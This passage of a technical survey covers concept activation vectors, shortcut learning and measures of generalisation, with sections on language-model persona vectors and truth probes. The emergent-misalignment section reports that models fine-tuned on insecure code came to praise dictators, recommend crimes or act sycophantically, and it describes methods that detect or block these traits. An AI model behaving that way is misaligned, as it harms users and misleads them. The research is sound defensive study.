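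Projection and the sensitivity penalty were compared with three other methods. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates altered images that change the network's answer, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label.

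The table averages their results over the nine datasets, using the true group labels where a method needs them.

| Method | Mean accuracy over the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

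CAV corrections helped with eight counterexamples per rare group, but Delzer and Bender did not test other numbers, so the minimum is unknown. The best-performing method needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher to judge about 4,000 generated images for a dataset of 1,000. Delzer and Bender used a network trained on unbiased data as the teacher. A hospital with a biased dataset would not have such a network, so a human expert would have to judge the images instead.

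Every method failed in some cases. In one set of tissue images, the colour of the slide revealed which hospital it came from. The penalty and counterfactual distillation left mean group accuracy almost unchanged at about 75%, while simple reweighting raised it to 81.8%. In photographs of blond and non-blond people, where the shortcut was gender, projection and the penalty raised mean group accuracy by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Many weak cues indicate gender, so one direction may not capture it.

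It was also difficult to choose a corrected network with two validation images per rare group. A network that is right half the time on such a group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. Among twenty independent settings with that accuracy, at least one would almost certainly get both right by luck. In one experiment, validation accuracy was highest with projection after the first layer, while test accuracy was highest with projection after the sixth.

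Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the group labels automatically, by clustering heatmaps of the pixels the network relied on. This worked well only for a simple artificial dataset. For hair colour, the clustering grouped photographs by background instead of gender. For the follicles, mean group accuracy was 68.8% using the penalty with automatic labels, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected network and 79.8% using the penalty with true labels.

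### When the direction contains more than the shortcut

These corrections assume that v represents the shortcut and little else. Kumar and colleagues proved that a concept classifier can give weight to features correlated with the concept, even when the concept alone is enough for classification. They conclude that removing the classifier's direction can reduce performance on the task or fail to remove the concept.

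The earlier pair of examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) shows how removing a direction can erase another feature and still leave the concept readable in some examples. Only the first coordinate belongs to the concept, but the classifier uses the diagonal. Projecting out the diagonal, with (0, 0) as the reference point, moves both examples to (0, 0), which erases the second feature along with the concept. An example at (1, −1), where the features disagree, does not move, so the concept is as readable there as before.

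Removing an inaccurate concept vector can severely reduce a network's accuracy. Suppose the background vector for network A is learned from the training data, where background and label match in 95% of inputs. The difference of means is (1.8, 2), about 42 degrees from the background axis. Projecting it out, again with (0, 0) as the reference point, turns A's output into a positive multiple of 0.9a₂ − a₁, so the object now pushes the output away from the correct class. Accuracy falls to 43.9% on ordinary data and to 24.4% when the background is independent of the label.

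One reply is to learn the vector within a single class, as Delzer and Bender advise. Among inputs of class +1, the object is equally visible on both backgrounds, so the difference of means is (0, 2), which is correct. But this requires images of that class both with and without the shortcut, and having only a few of either gives a noisy vector. Suppose a layer has 512 activations with standard normal noise, and the background changes one of them by 2. Comparing the mean of eight rare images with the mean of a large group of common ones would typically give a vector about 76 degrees from the correct direction.

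Removing random directions provides a baseline for the effect of removing a concept direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used this control on the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, projected out its direction, and repeated this until no new linear classifier could predict the property. They then compared how much BERT's word prediction worsened with how much it worsened after removing the same number of random directions. How easily a classifier could predict a property did not correlate with how much word prediction worsened when the property was removed.

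These objections weaken a negative result more than a positive one. If accuracy does not improve, the vector or the layer may be wrong, or the projection may have removed useful features too. If worst-group accuracy rises well above what removing random directions achieves, the network almost certainly relied on misleading information along v. That information may still represent a related concept instead of the named one, such as the department when the analyst meant to remove the scanner.

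### Changing the input instead

An experimenter who can edit the input does not need a CAV. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a network's output f as

effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where E is an average over inputs and "do" means that someone sets the concept while leaving everything else about the input alone. Merely comparing images that have the concept with images that lack it can mislead. In the training data for network B, the average output is 0.9 for inputs with background +1 and −0.9 for those with background −1. The difference of 1.8 arises because the object tends to match the background. If someone swaps only the background, B's output does not change, so the causal effect is 0. For network A, the plain comparison gives 7.8 and the causal effect is 6.

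Changing the input tests the whole network, including any route by which the shortcut bypasses the direction v. It also makes a large, realistic change, so it would reveal the shortcut in the network where tanh masks it. The edit is hard to make when the shortcut occurs naturally, as with the scanner. Goyal and colleagues use a generative model to change the concept, so their result depends on whether the generative model changes anything else.

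An average effect can also be zero because the concept raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others. The effect measures only how much the network relies on the concept. To find out whether that reliance reduces accuracy, the experimenter still needs labelled data in which the concept is a misleading cue.

### Searching for concepts with unstable effects

In the experiments so far, the experimenter knew which shortcut to remove. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes DISC, a method for finding candidate shortcuts. It starts with a bank of named concepts, such as "bed" and "wrinkle", and uses an image generator to make examples for each CAV. It then clusters the training images within each class and combines clusters from different classes into several "environments".

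For each environment j, DISC calculates Mⱼ, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights of the last layer. This shows how the images in that environment would change the weights if the network trained on them alone. The score for concept i is

instability = variance over j of (vᵢ · Mⱼ) for class y

where y is the class most strongly associated with the concept. Wu and colleagues call this "concept sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from the slope S(x).

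With the usual cross-entropy loss, vᵢ · Mⱼ is the average, over the images in the environment, of the presence score times the error in the predicted probability of class y. A concept therefore gets a high score if it is associated with errors more in some environments than in others. For example, values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in three environments have a variance of about 0.13, while a value of 0.4 in all three gives a variance of zero.

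DISC corrects the network by mixing pictures of the unstable concept into training images of other classes. For example, if beds appear mostly with cats, it blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs. Wu and colleagues report that DISC beat the best earlier methods by 7.5% on an object-recognition task and by 9.6% on a skin-lesion task.

The method cannot find a concept that is missing from the bank. It also cannot separate cats from beds if every cat in the training data is on a bed, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A shortcut that behaves the same way in every environment gets a low score, so the method could miss a hospital tag on every fracture image. A legitimate concept could also get a high score if it is visible in only some environments, as a cat's face might be.

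### Correcting some shortcuts and missing others

Real data often contain several shortcuts, and correcting one can make some groups worse off. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why with a linear model. The method edits inputs instead of removing CAVs. It randomises a shortcut, for instance by swapping backgrounds, and trains on the result. In the model, a group's margin is

margin = strength of the object + uncorrected shortcuts that point to the right label − uncorrected shortcuts that point to the wrong label

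and the network classifies the group correctly if the margin is positive.

Suppose the object has a strength of 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. When only the background is misleading, the margin is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the network is right. Correcting the watermark removes its contribution and leaves a margin of 3 − 4 = −1, so the network is now wrong. In the worst group, where both shortcuts are misleading, the same correction raises the margin from −3 to −1. Correcting only the background instead would raise it to 3 − 2 = 1, and the network would be right. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as more shortcuts are corrected, although accuracy can fall in individual groups.

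Real networks largely followed the same pattern. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark as a second shortcut.

| Shortcuts corrected | Only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Background and watermark | not reported separately | 98.2% |

Correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%. Accuracy dropped to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one from the other class but kept the old label. An edit that changes the object resembles a CAV that points partly along the object's direction, since both teach the network to ignore features it should use.

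In another experiment, Alavi planted eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs and corrected four. Accuracy fell by 42 points in groups where only the other four were misleading. A single intervention can also miss a shortcut. In the same networks, randomising one of the eight rarely changed an answer, because the other seven together had more influence. A search based on changed answers found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while one based on changes in the class scores found all eight. Unchanged accuracy after removing a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it.

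No intervention can rule out a shortcut that nobody tested. Alavi gives a statistical bound on errors under distribution shift, but it covers only changes that the tested edits can produce. No method that uses training data alone could do better, since two processes can generate the same data but differ in which feature is stable.

Automatic searches find some shortcuts but miss others. Anders and colleagues ranked ImageNet classes by how distinctly their heatmaps clustered, and found occasional shortcuts even among the twenty lowest-ranked classes. When they gave some handwritten eights a special colour, the network often mistook other digits in that colour for eights, but the clustering score for eights stayed near zero.

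Similarly, an analyst could remove the scanner direction from the hip-fracture network and see accuracy rise on patients matched by scanner, while the network still used the department and the urgency of the order. Badgeley and colleagues could match patients on those variables because the hospital had recorded them. Their test would also have missed a shortcut based on information that wasn't in the records.

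## Concept directions and generalisation in language models

Researchers find concept directions in language models much as they do in image networks. Some use these directions to score a model's training examples and forecast how further training will change its behaviour. This comes closer than the image studies to predicting generalisation from concept scores on individual inputs, but the forecast is of how a personality trait spreads, not of accuracy on new data.

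### From contrasting texts to a direction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces an activation for every token. To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), researchers average the activations over responses that show the trait, do the same for responses that don't, and subtract:

v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

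This is again a difference of means, so it points the same way as a pattern CAV. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, call the result a persona vector. Their procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Nobody has to collect examples, because the model generates them itself when prompted to exhibit or suppress the trait (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) treats "persona vector" and "concept activation vector" as two names for the same thing.

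Texts also allow a cleaner contrast than photographs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had a model write a response, then read it after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so its wording could not cause the difference in activations.

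Generalisation here also means more than giving right answers on new data. A language model that is fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset, may carry over something that nobody wanted it to learn. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to unrelated questions, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. How often it occurs depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a set of 48.

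In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) interpret this as shortcut learning. Betley and colleagues generated the code by asking for hidden flaws, as if a malicious programmer had written it. Every example therefore teaches both a task (writing insecure code) and a persona (someone who means harm). Nothing in the data separates the two, just as nothing in a set of images separates an object from a background that always appears with it. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

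### Scoring a training example

Chen and colleagues score each training example by its projection difference:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response in the training data, y′ is the response the model would give without further training, and a is the activation. For example, if the training response has a projection of 2 along v and the model's own response has a projection of 1, the difference is 1, so training on the example should push the model towards the trait. If both projections are 2, the difference is 0, and training on the example should not change the trait. The vector filter, a score that takes less compute, is v · a(x, y), which is the presence score applied to a text instead of an image.

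This forecast uses a training example's score to predict how a later version of the model will behave on other prompts. A high score for a harmful trait predicts that the model will generalise badly. None of the three forms of the hypothesis set out at the start covers this forecast.

Kowal and colleagues, several of them at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, tested such scores on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned the model again and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were from 0 to 100. This made the model markedly less evil in every setting, while training on only the highest-scoring examples made it more evil. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a rating of about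 1. Training on only the highest-scoring examples gave a rating of around 10, according to FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence*.

This is good evidence that the scores rank training examples usefully. It doesn't show that the score of any one example is accurate, because Kowal and colleagues removed examples in large groups.

### Why projections fail when the topics differ

Kowal and colleagues also explain when the cheap scores should work. Their own method, Concept Influence, estimates how training on one example z would change the model's projection along v on a test prompt. If one ignores the curvature of the loss, the estimate is, up to sign and scale,

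v · M ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on example z with respect to the activations. The matrix M describes how far a change in the weights made for the training example also moves the activations on the test prompt. The full method keeps M and a correction for curvature. Replacing M with the identity matrix leaves v · ∇L(z), which is roughly proportional to the projection difference.

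That replacement assumes that whatever the model learns from the training example generalises fully to the test prompt. Suppose 100% of the effect of a medical text carried over to a question about revenge, but only 10% of the effect of a mathematics text did. Two such texts with equal projections would have very different effects, but the projection difference would give them the same score.

The results fit this explanation. Projections worked well for medical advice and opinions, which resemble the test questions, but were much less reliable for data whose topics were far from those of the questions. For the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This may also be simply because a wrong calculation contains little that looks evil. Concept Influence did better, but took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection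 difference and 57 for the vector filter.

On real conversations written by volunteers, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the evil score to only 0.8. Using less data may explain part of this difference, because the evil score rose with the amount of training.

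A persona vector can also pick up a topic instead of a trait. For one question about revenge, Kowal and colleagues looked at which groups of training texts most influenced the "evil" direction. The top group concerned slavery and race relations, and nearly all its influence came from the harmful half of the data. They count this as a success because the topic is closer to evil than the tax and cookery texts that an older method picked out. But if the vector picks up the topic, a balanced history lesson about slavery could also get a high score. The CAV for "CEO" that ranked pinstripes highest has the same weakness.

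### Forecasting the effect of a whole dataset

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast a model's behaviour without naming a concept. Before training a model on a candidate dataset, they average its activations on that data, add a multiple of this average to its activations, and see how its answers change. Their datasets look harmless but shift a model's preferences, for example by making it more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. The table gives the share of answers that named each target.

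| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts were close, one had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the forecast for New York was completely wrong. Wang and colleagues chose the multiple that gave the best result, so even the close forecasts benefited from hindsight. But a keyword search and a language model asked to read the data found nothing suspicious, so the activations contained information that neither of them found in the text.

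Nadaf instead calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning should shift the model's preference towards misaligned answers on each of 75 groups of questions, and used this as a forecast. The forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts during training, up to 375 steps later. This correlation is across questions, and Nadaf concludes that it mostly shows which questions are easily shifted by any training. Across datasets, the forecast was misleading. It was higher for ordinary friendly chat (0.0233) than for insecure code (0.0192), and higher still for insecure code with scrambled prompts (0.0316).

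Whether fine-tuning causes broad misalignment depends on the form of the training data as well as its content. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause broad misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. A score based only on content would therefore give false positives on the documents.

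### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

A forecast is more convincing if blocking the direction also prevents the behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues proposed a way to block directions in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). They find candidate directions in the activations with either principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation, or a sparse autoencoder. They then label the ones that represent an unwanted concept and project these out throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them.

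Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT with their own method, GRASP, which needs no labels. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix, written as two vectors u and w. It then starts again from the original model and removes that pattern from every later gradient g:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uwᵀ⟩ uwᵀ

The angle brackets mean multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. The model can still use the persona as it did before, but fine-tuning cannot make it rely more on the persona along this pattern. The table shows their results for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code. "Task success" is the share of its programs with security flaws, since the model was trained to produce them.

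| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Difference of means, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Difference of means, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT reduced misalignment considerably but made the model worse at the task. The difference of means is the most informative row for CAVs, because this method finds a direction from labelled examples in the same way as a pattern CAV and blocks it in the gradient, as GRASP does. The method worked at first, but most of the misalignment came back during the second pass. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model had found other directions for the same persona.

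A version of CAFT that took its directions from GRASP instead of from labels also did poorly on data with a natural bias. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, choosing posts so that 70% leaned to the political right. The share of right-leaning answers on unrelated political questions rose from 33.6% to 47.3%. Projecting out the direction during fine-tuning, as CAFT does, only reduced this to 45.9%, while GRASP reduced it to 39.7%. However, GRASP could miss a weak shortcut, because its proof assumes that the unwanted pattern dominates the weight change.

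Nadaf found that such a correction can also stop a model from doing the task it was trained on. Projecting four persona directions out of the activations during fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model's score for giving the bad advice it had been trained to give also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000, although the two measures overlap, so a fall in one would partly bring down the other. Projecting the directions out only after fine-tuning removed just 36% of the misalignment.

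When Nadaf blocked the same directions in the weight gradient, the result barely changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). GRASP also works on the gradient but succeeded, probably because it takes its pattern from the weight change itself, while Nadaf's directions came from activations. Training may not change the weights along the same direction that represents a persona in the activations.

### Steering that works on only some inputs

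A steering vector is a concept direction that someone adds to a model's activations to change its answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors for 40 behaviours on two chat models, using questions with two possible answers. They added λv to the activation, with λ between −1.5 and 1.5, and measured

steerability = slope of (score of the answer with the behaviour − score of the other answer) against λ

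The slope for a single question is concept sensitivity measured with larger steps, and the share of questions with a positive slope is in effect a TCAV score. For several behaviours, almost half the questions had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the behaviour less likely on those questions. The TCAV score for these behaviours would be only slightly above 0.5, even where the average slope was positive.

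Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. For some behaviours, the vector worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B. It often also mattered whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these letters and words in the examples used to compute each vector. Balancing the concept examples can therefore remove a bias from the vector while the model's response to the vector stays biased.

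They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steerability before and after this change had a rank correlation of 0.891 in the Llama model and 0.694 in the Qwen model. This is encouraging, but high correlations are easier to get when behaviours vary widely, and the 40 tested ranged from easy to steer to hardly steerable. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model also tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.769. Steerability therefore depends largely on the behaviour and its examples, which makes it a poor measure for comparing models.

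Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined whether the examples used to build a steering vector can predict how reliable it will be. Each pair of examples gives a difference in activations, and the vector is the average of these differences. Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. For instance, the differences (1, 0) and (1, 0) have the same average as (1, 3) and (1, −3), but each of the second pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that average. Steering was also more reliable when the vector separated the two kinds of example well.

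For image networks, good separation was weak evidence that a network used a concept. Braun's result is more favourable, but it concerns whether adding a vector changes answers to questions like those used to build it, not whether the model will do well on different data. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compared seven ways of writing the example prompts. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, but the effects of each varied widely and were often the opposite of the intended ones.

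Persona vectors also vary with the data they come from. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) finds that different kinds of harmful training data correspond to largely different directions. The closest pair, code and medical advice, has a similarity of only 0.27. Nadaf reports much more overlap between domains, but uses a different measure and a different way of finding the directions. Persona vectors are surprisingly stable as training continues, however. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a sycophancy vector from a model trained on only 12.6 billion tokens, a tiny part of its full training, still made a finished model more sycophantic.

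### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

The most direct tests of concept directions under distribution shift concern truth. Researchers train a linear probe to separate the activations of true statements from those of false ones, then test it on statements of another kind. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on every layer of a Llama model, using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one.

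A probe can take a shortcut by detecting only whether the city is in the named country. This gives the right answer for every plain statement, but negation reverses the relationship, so the probe will be wrong on every negated statement. It fails as network A does when the background reverses, and its accuracy on familiar statements does not reveal the problem.

The fault was present in only some layers. In the seventh layer, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a direction that does not reverse explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the direction that does not reverse explained more than the other, and the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements. The earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy was one of the worst an analyst could have chosen.

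Probes can also perform worse under other shifts in the data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they had trained on, but a probe for one unusual form of lying scored only 0.28 on other kinds. Training on all the kinds together restored high performance, but this does not show how such a probe would do on a kind it has not seen. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes for how well language learners write. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, their agreement with human grades fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on new collections of texts. There they beat a simple baseline by only 0.043. The probes seem to have relied on the language and topic of the texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, also reports difficulties with very long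 texts and conversations of several turns.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that medical truth probes still largely work when the style of the text changes, for example from formal to informal, but fail to transfer between two collections of exam questions for the same task.

The activations still contain the information despite these failures. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) shows that new probes work well when researchers train them on the shifted data, so the shift changes the relation between the activations and the correct answer. The CAVs that Ramaswamy and colleagues learned from two image collections differed in a similar way. Comparing directions may help to predict such failures. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), the similarity of two probes correlated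 at 0.59 with how well each worked on the other's task.

### What carries over to image networks

The test by Kowal and colleagues could work for images. An analyst could score the fracture images in the hip study along a scanner CAV, remove those with the highest scores, retrain the network and test it on matched patients. If this raised accuracy more than removing the same number of random fracture images did, the scores would have identified images from which the network learned the shortcut. The CAV would have to represent the scanner alone, because if it partly represented fractures, the analyst would also remove the images with the clearest fractures.

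The projection difference has no counterpart in an ordinary image classifier. A language model takes the training response as part of its input, so two responses to the same prompt give different activations. An image network doesn't take the label as input, so its activation is the same whatever the label, and the difference would always be zero. The method also needs a model that already represents the trait, which a pretrained language model does but an image network with random starting weights does not.

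Persona vectors also have an easier outcome to forecast. The training text shows a trait, the vector represents that trait, and the judge looks for it in the new answers. A scanner's score measures something different from the outcome, because the loss of accuracy also depends on how scanners correlate with fractures at the next hospital.

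## How to test whether a concept score measures generalisation

Kim and colleagues' experiment on four caption networks is still the closest thing to a test of whether concept scores predict accuracy under distribution shift, but four networks are far too few to settle the question. Researchers have tested other proposed measures of generalisation, such as the size of a network's weights, on thousands of networks. Many predicted generalisation poorly, for reasons that would also apply to concept scores.

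### Lessons from large comparisons

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks. For the main comparison, they varied seven training choices, including depth, batch size and learning rate, across three values each and trained a network for every combination, 2,187 in all. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, because otherwise some networks would have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

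They then checked, for every pair of networks, whether a measure put the two in the same order as their generalisation gaps. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the result:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

A useless measure can do well on this test. One that uses only a network's depth, and guesses between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362 on these networks. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in a single training choice, and averaged the results. The depth-only measure then drops to 0.11. A well-known measure based on how far each layer can stretch its input scored −0.434, so it ranked most pairs backwards. One of the best measures, based on how small a change to the weights can cause errors on the training data, scored 0.516. For comparison, the true gap plus a random error of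 about two percentage points scored 0.487.

Like the depth-only measure, a concept score could correlate with generalisation without being a useful measure of it. Suppose vision transformers respond less to a scanner CAV than convolutional networks do, and also happen to generalise better. The score would correlate with accuracy in a mixed group of networks, but it would not help in choosing between two transformers.

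A measure can also do well on average and still fail in particular settings. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one choice, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks per setting with different random seeds, giving 100 comparisons per pair, and counted how often each measure ranked the two networks in the wrong order. Some measures did well on average, but every one was wrong in all the comparisons for at least one pair. The worst case is a harsh standard for a measure meant for a narrow range of settings, so it helps that the paper also reports the error rate each measure stayed below in 90% of the pairs.

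Dziugaite and colleagues could use 328 of 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in the networks' width. In the other pairs, the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from the effect of the random seed.

### Accuracy on ordinary test data is the baseline to beat

Both comparisons concerned i.i.d. data. Under distribution shift, a concept score has a strong competitor in i.i.d. accuracy, which takes very little effort to measure. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 networks and simpler classifiers and plotted each one's i.i.d. accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. After both accuracies were transformed with Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, the points lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.5% of the variation for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, 98.4%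 for satellite photographs from later years, and 88.1% for pretrained networks tested on wildlife photographs from new cameras.

On shifts like these there is little left for a concept score to explain, and a simple correlation with shifted accuracy proves almost nothing. The partial correlation removes what i.i.d. accuracy already accounts for. If s is the score, i the i.i.d. accuracy and a the shifted accuracy, it is

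ρ(s, a given i) = [ρ(s, a) − ρ(s, i)·ρ(i, a)] / √[(1 − ρ(s, i)²)(1 − ρ(i, a)²)]

A concept score has to predict effective robustness, which is how far a network's accuracy on shifted data lies above or below the value predicted from its i.i.d. accuracy. A score can correlate with shifted accuracy mainly because both correlate with i.i.d. accuracy. Suppose a score correlates at 0.6 with shifted accuracy and 0.7 with i.i.d. accuracy, and the two accuracies correlate at 0.85. The partial correlation between the score and shifted accuracy, controlling for i.i.d. accuracy, is then 0.01.

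Miller and colleagues offer a theory of the line that also suggests where it should fail. They model each class as a round cloud of points. A shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and their spread by γ, and pushes the clouds in a random direction. With many dimensions, a random direction will hardly ever line up with the features that a classifier uses, so for every linear classifier

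Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(i.i.d. accuracy)

When a shortcut fails, the shift is anything but random, because it changes exactly the feature on which some of the networks rely.

### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues themselves found an exception in Camelyon17, where networks detect tumours in tissue slides and the shifted data come from a new hospital. Among networks with 95% i.i.d. accuracy, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

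*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) examined the same slides more closely. Teney and colleagues froze ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last linear layer, varying the seed and the length of training. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty on similar gradients that pushed the layers to rely on different features. Within one pretrained network, the versions with higher i.i.d. accuracy often did worse at the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten pretrained networks together and kept only the ordinary versions trained for ten epochs, so a narrow choice of networks can hide the trade-off. They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

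Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) treat a strong positive correlation, the "line", as a fault in the test data. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a network's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the popular datasets they checked still have a line. Success on such a dataset would be weak evidence that a concept score detects shortcuts.

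Networks with higher i.i.d. accuracy can also have higher accuracy on a shifted test set as a whole, but lower accuracy on a subset of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for such subsets, which in some cases made up more than half of the set. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes an example from this group's work in which chest X-ray networks that were better overall were worse for patients with pleural conditions. A search through many images will find some of these subsets by chance, so they should be checked on networks that were not used in the search.

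A concept score could add information when two networks have the same i.i.d. accuracy but rely on a shortcut to different degrees. In the first worked example, a network that outputs a₁ + 0.93a₂ and network A, which outputs a₁ + 3a₂, both have an i.i.d. accuracy of 95.1%. When the background is independent of the label, their accuracies are 75.1% and 51.1% respectively. The TCAV score for the background is 1 in both networks, but the sensitivities are 0.93 and 3.

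### Test sets that expose a shortcut

The harshest test reverses the link between shortcut and label. In *Colored MNIST*, a set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three versions, with links of +90%, +80% and −90%. Standard methods are accurate on the first two and poor on the third. More varied data helps only if some of it contradicts the shortcut. Adding a version with a link of +70% did not solve the problem, but adding one with −80% brought the worst result much closer to the typical one.

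In natural data, the subgroup where the shortcut fails serves the same purpose. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a study of collapsed lungs in which many of the X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network can learn to detect the tube, and will then miss patients who have not yet been treated.

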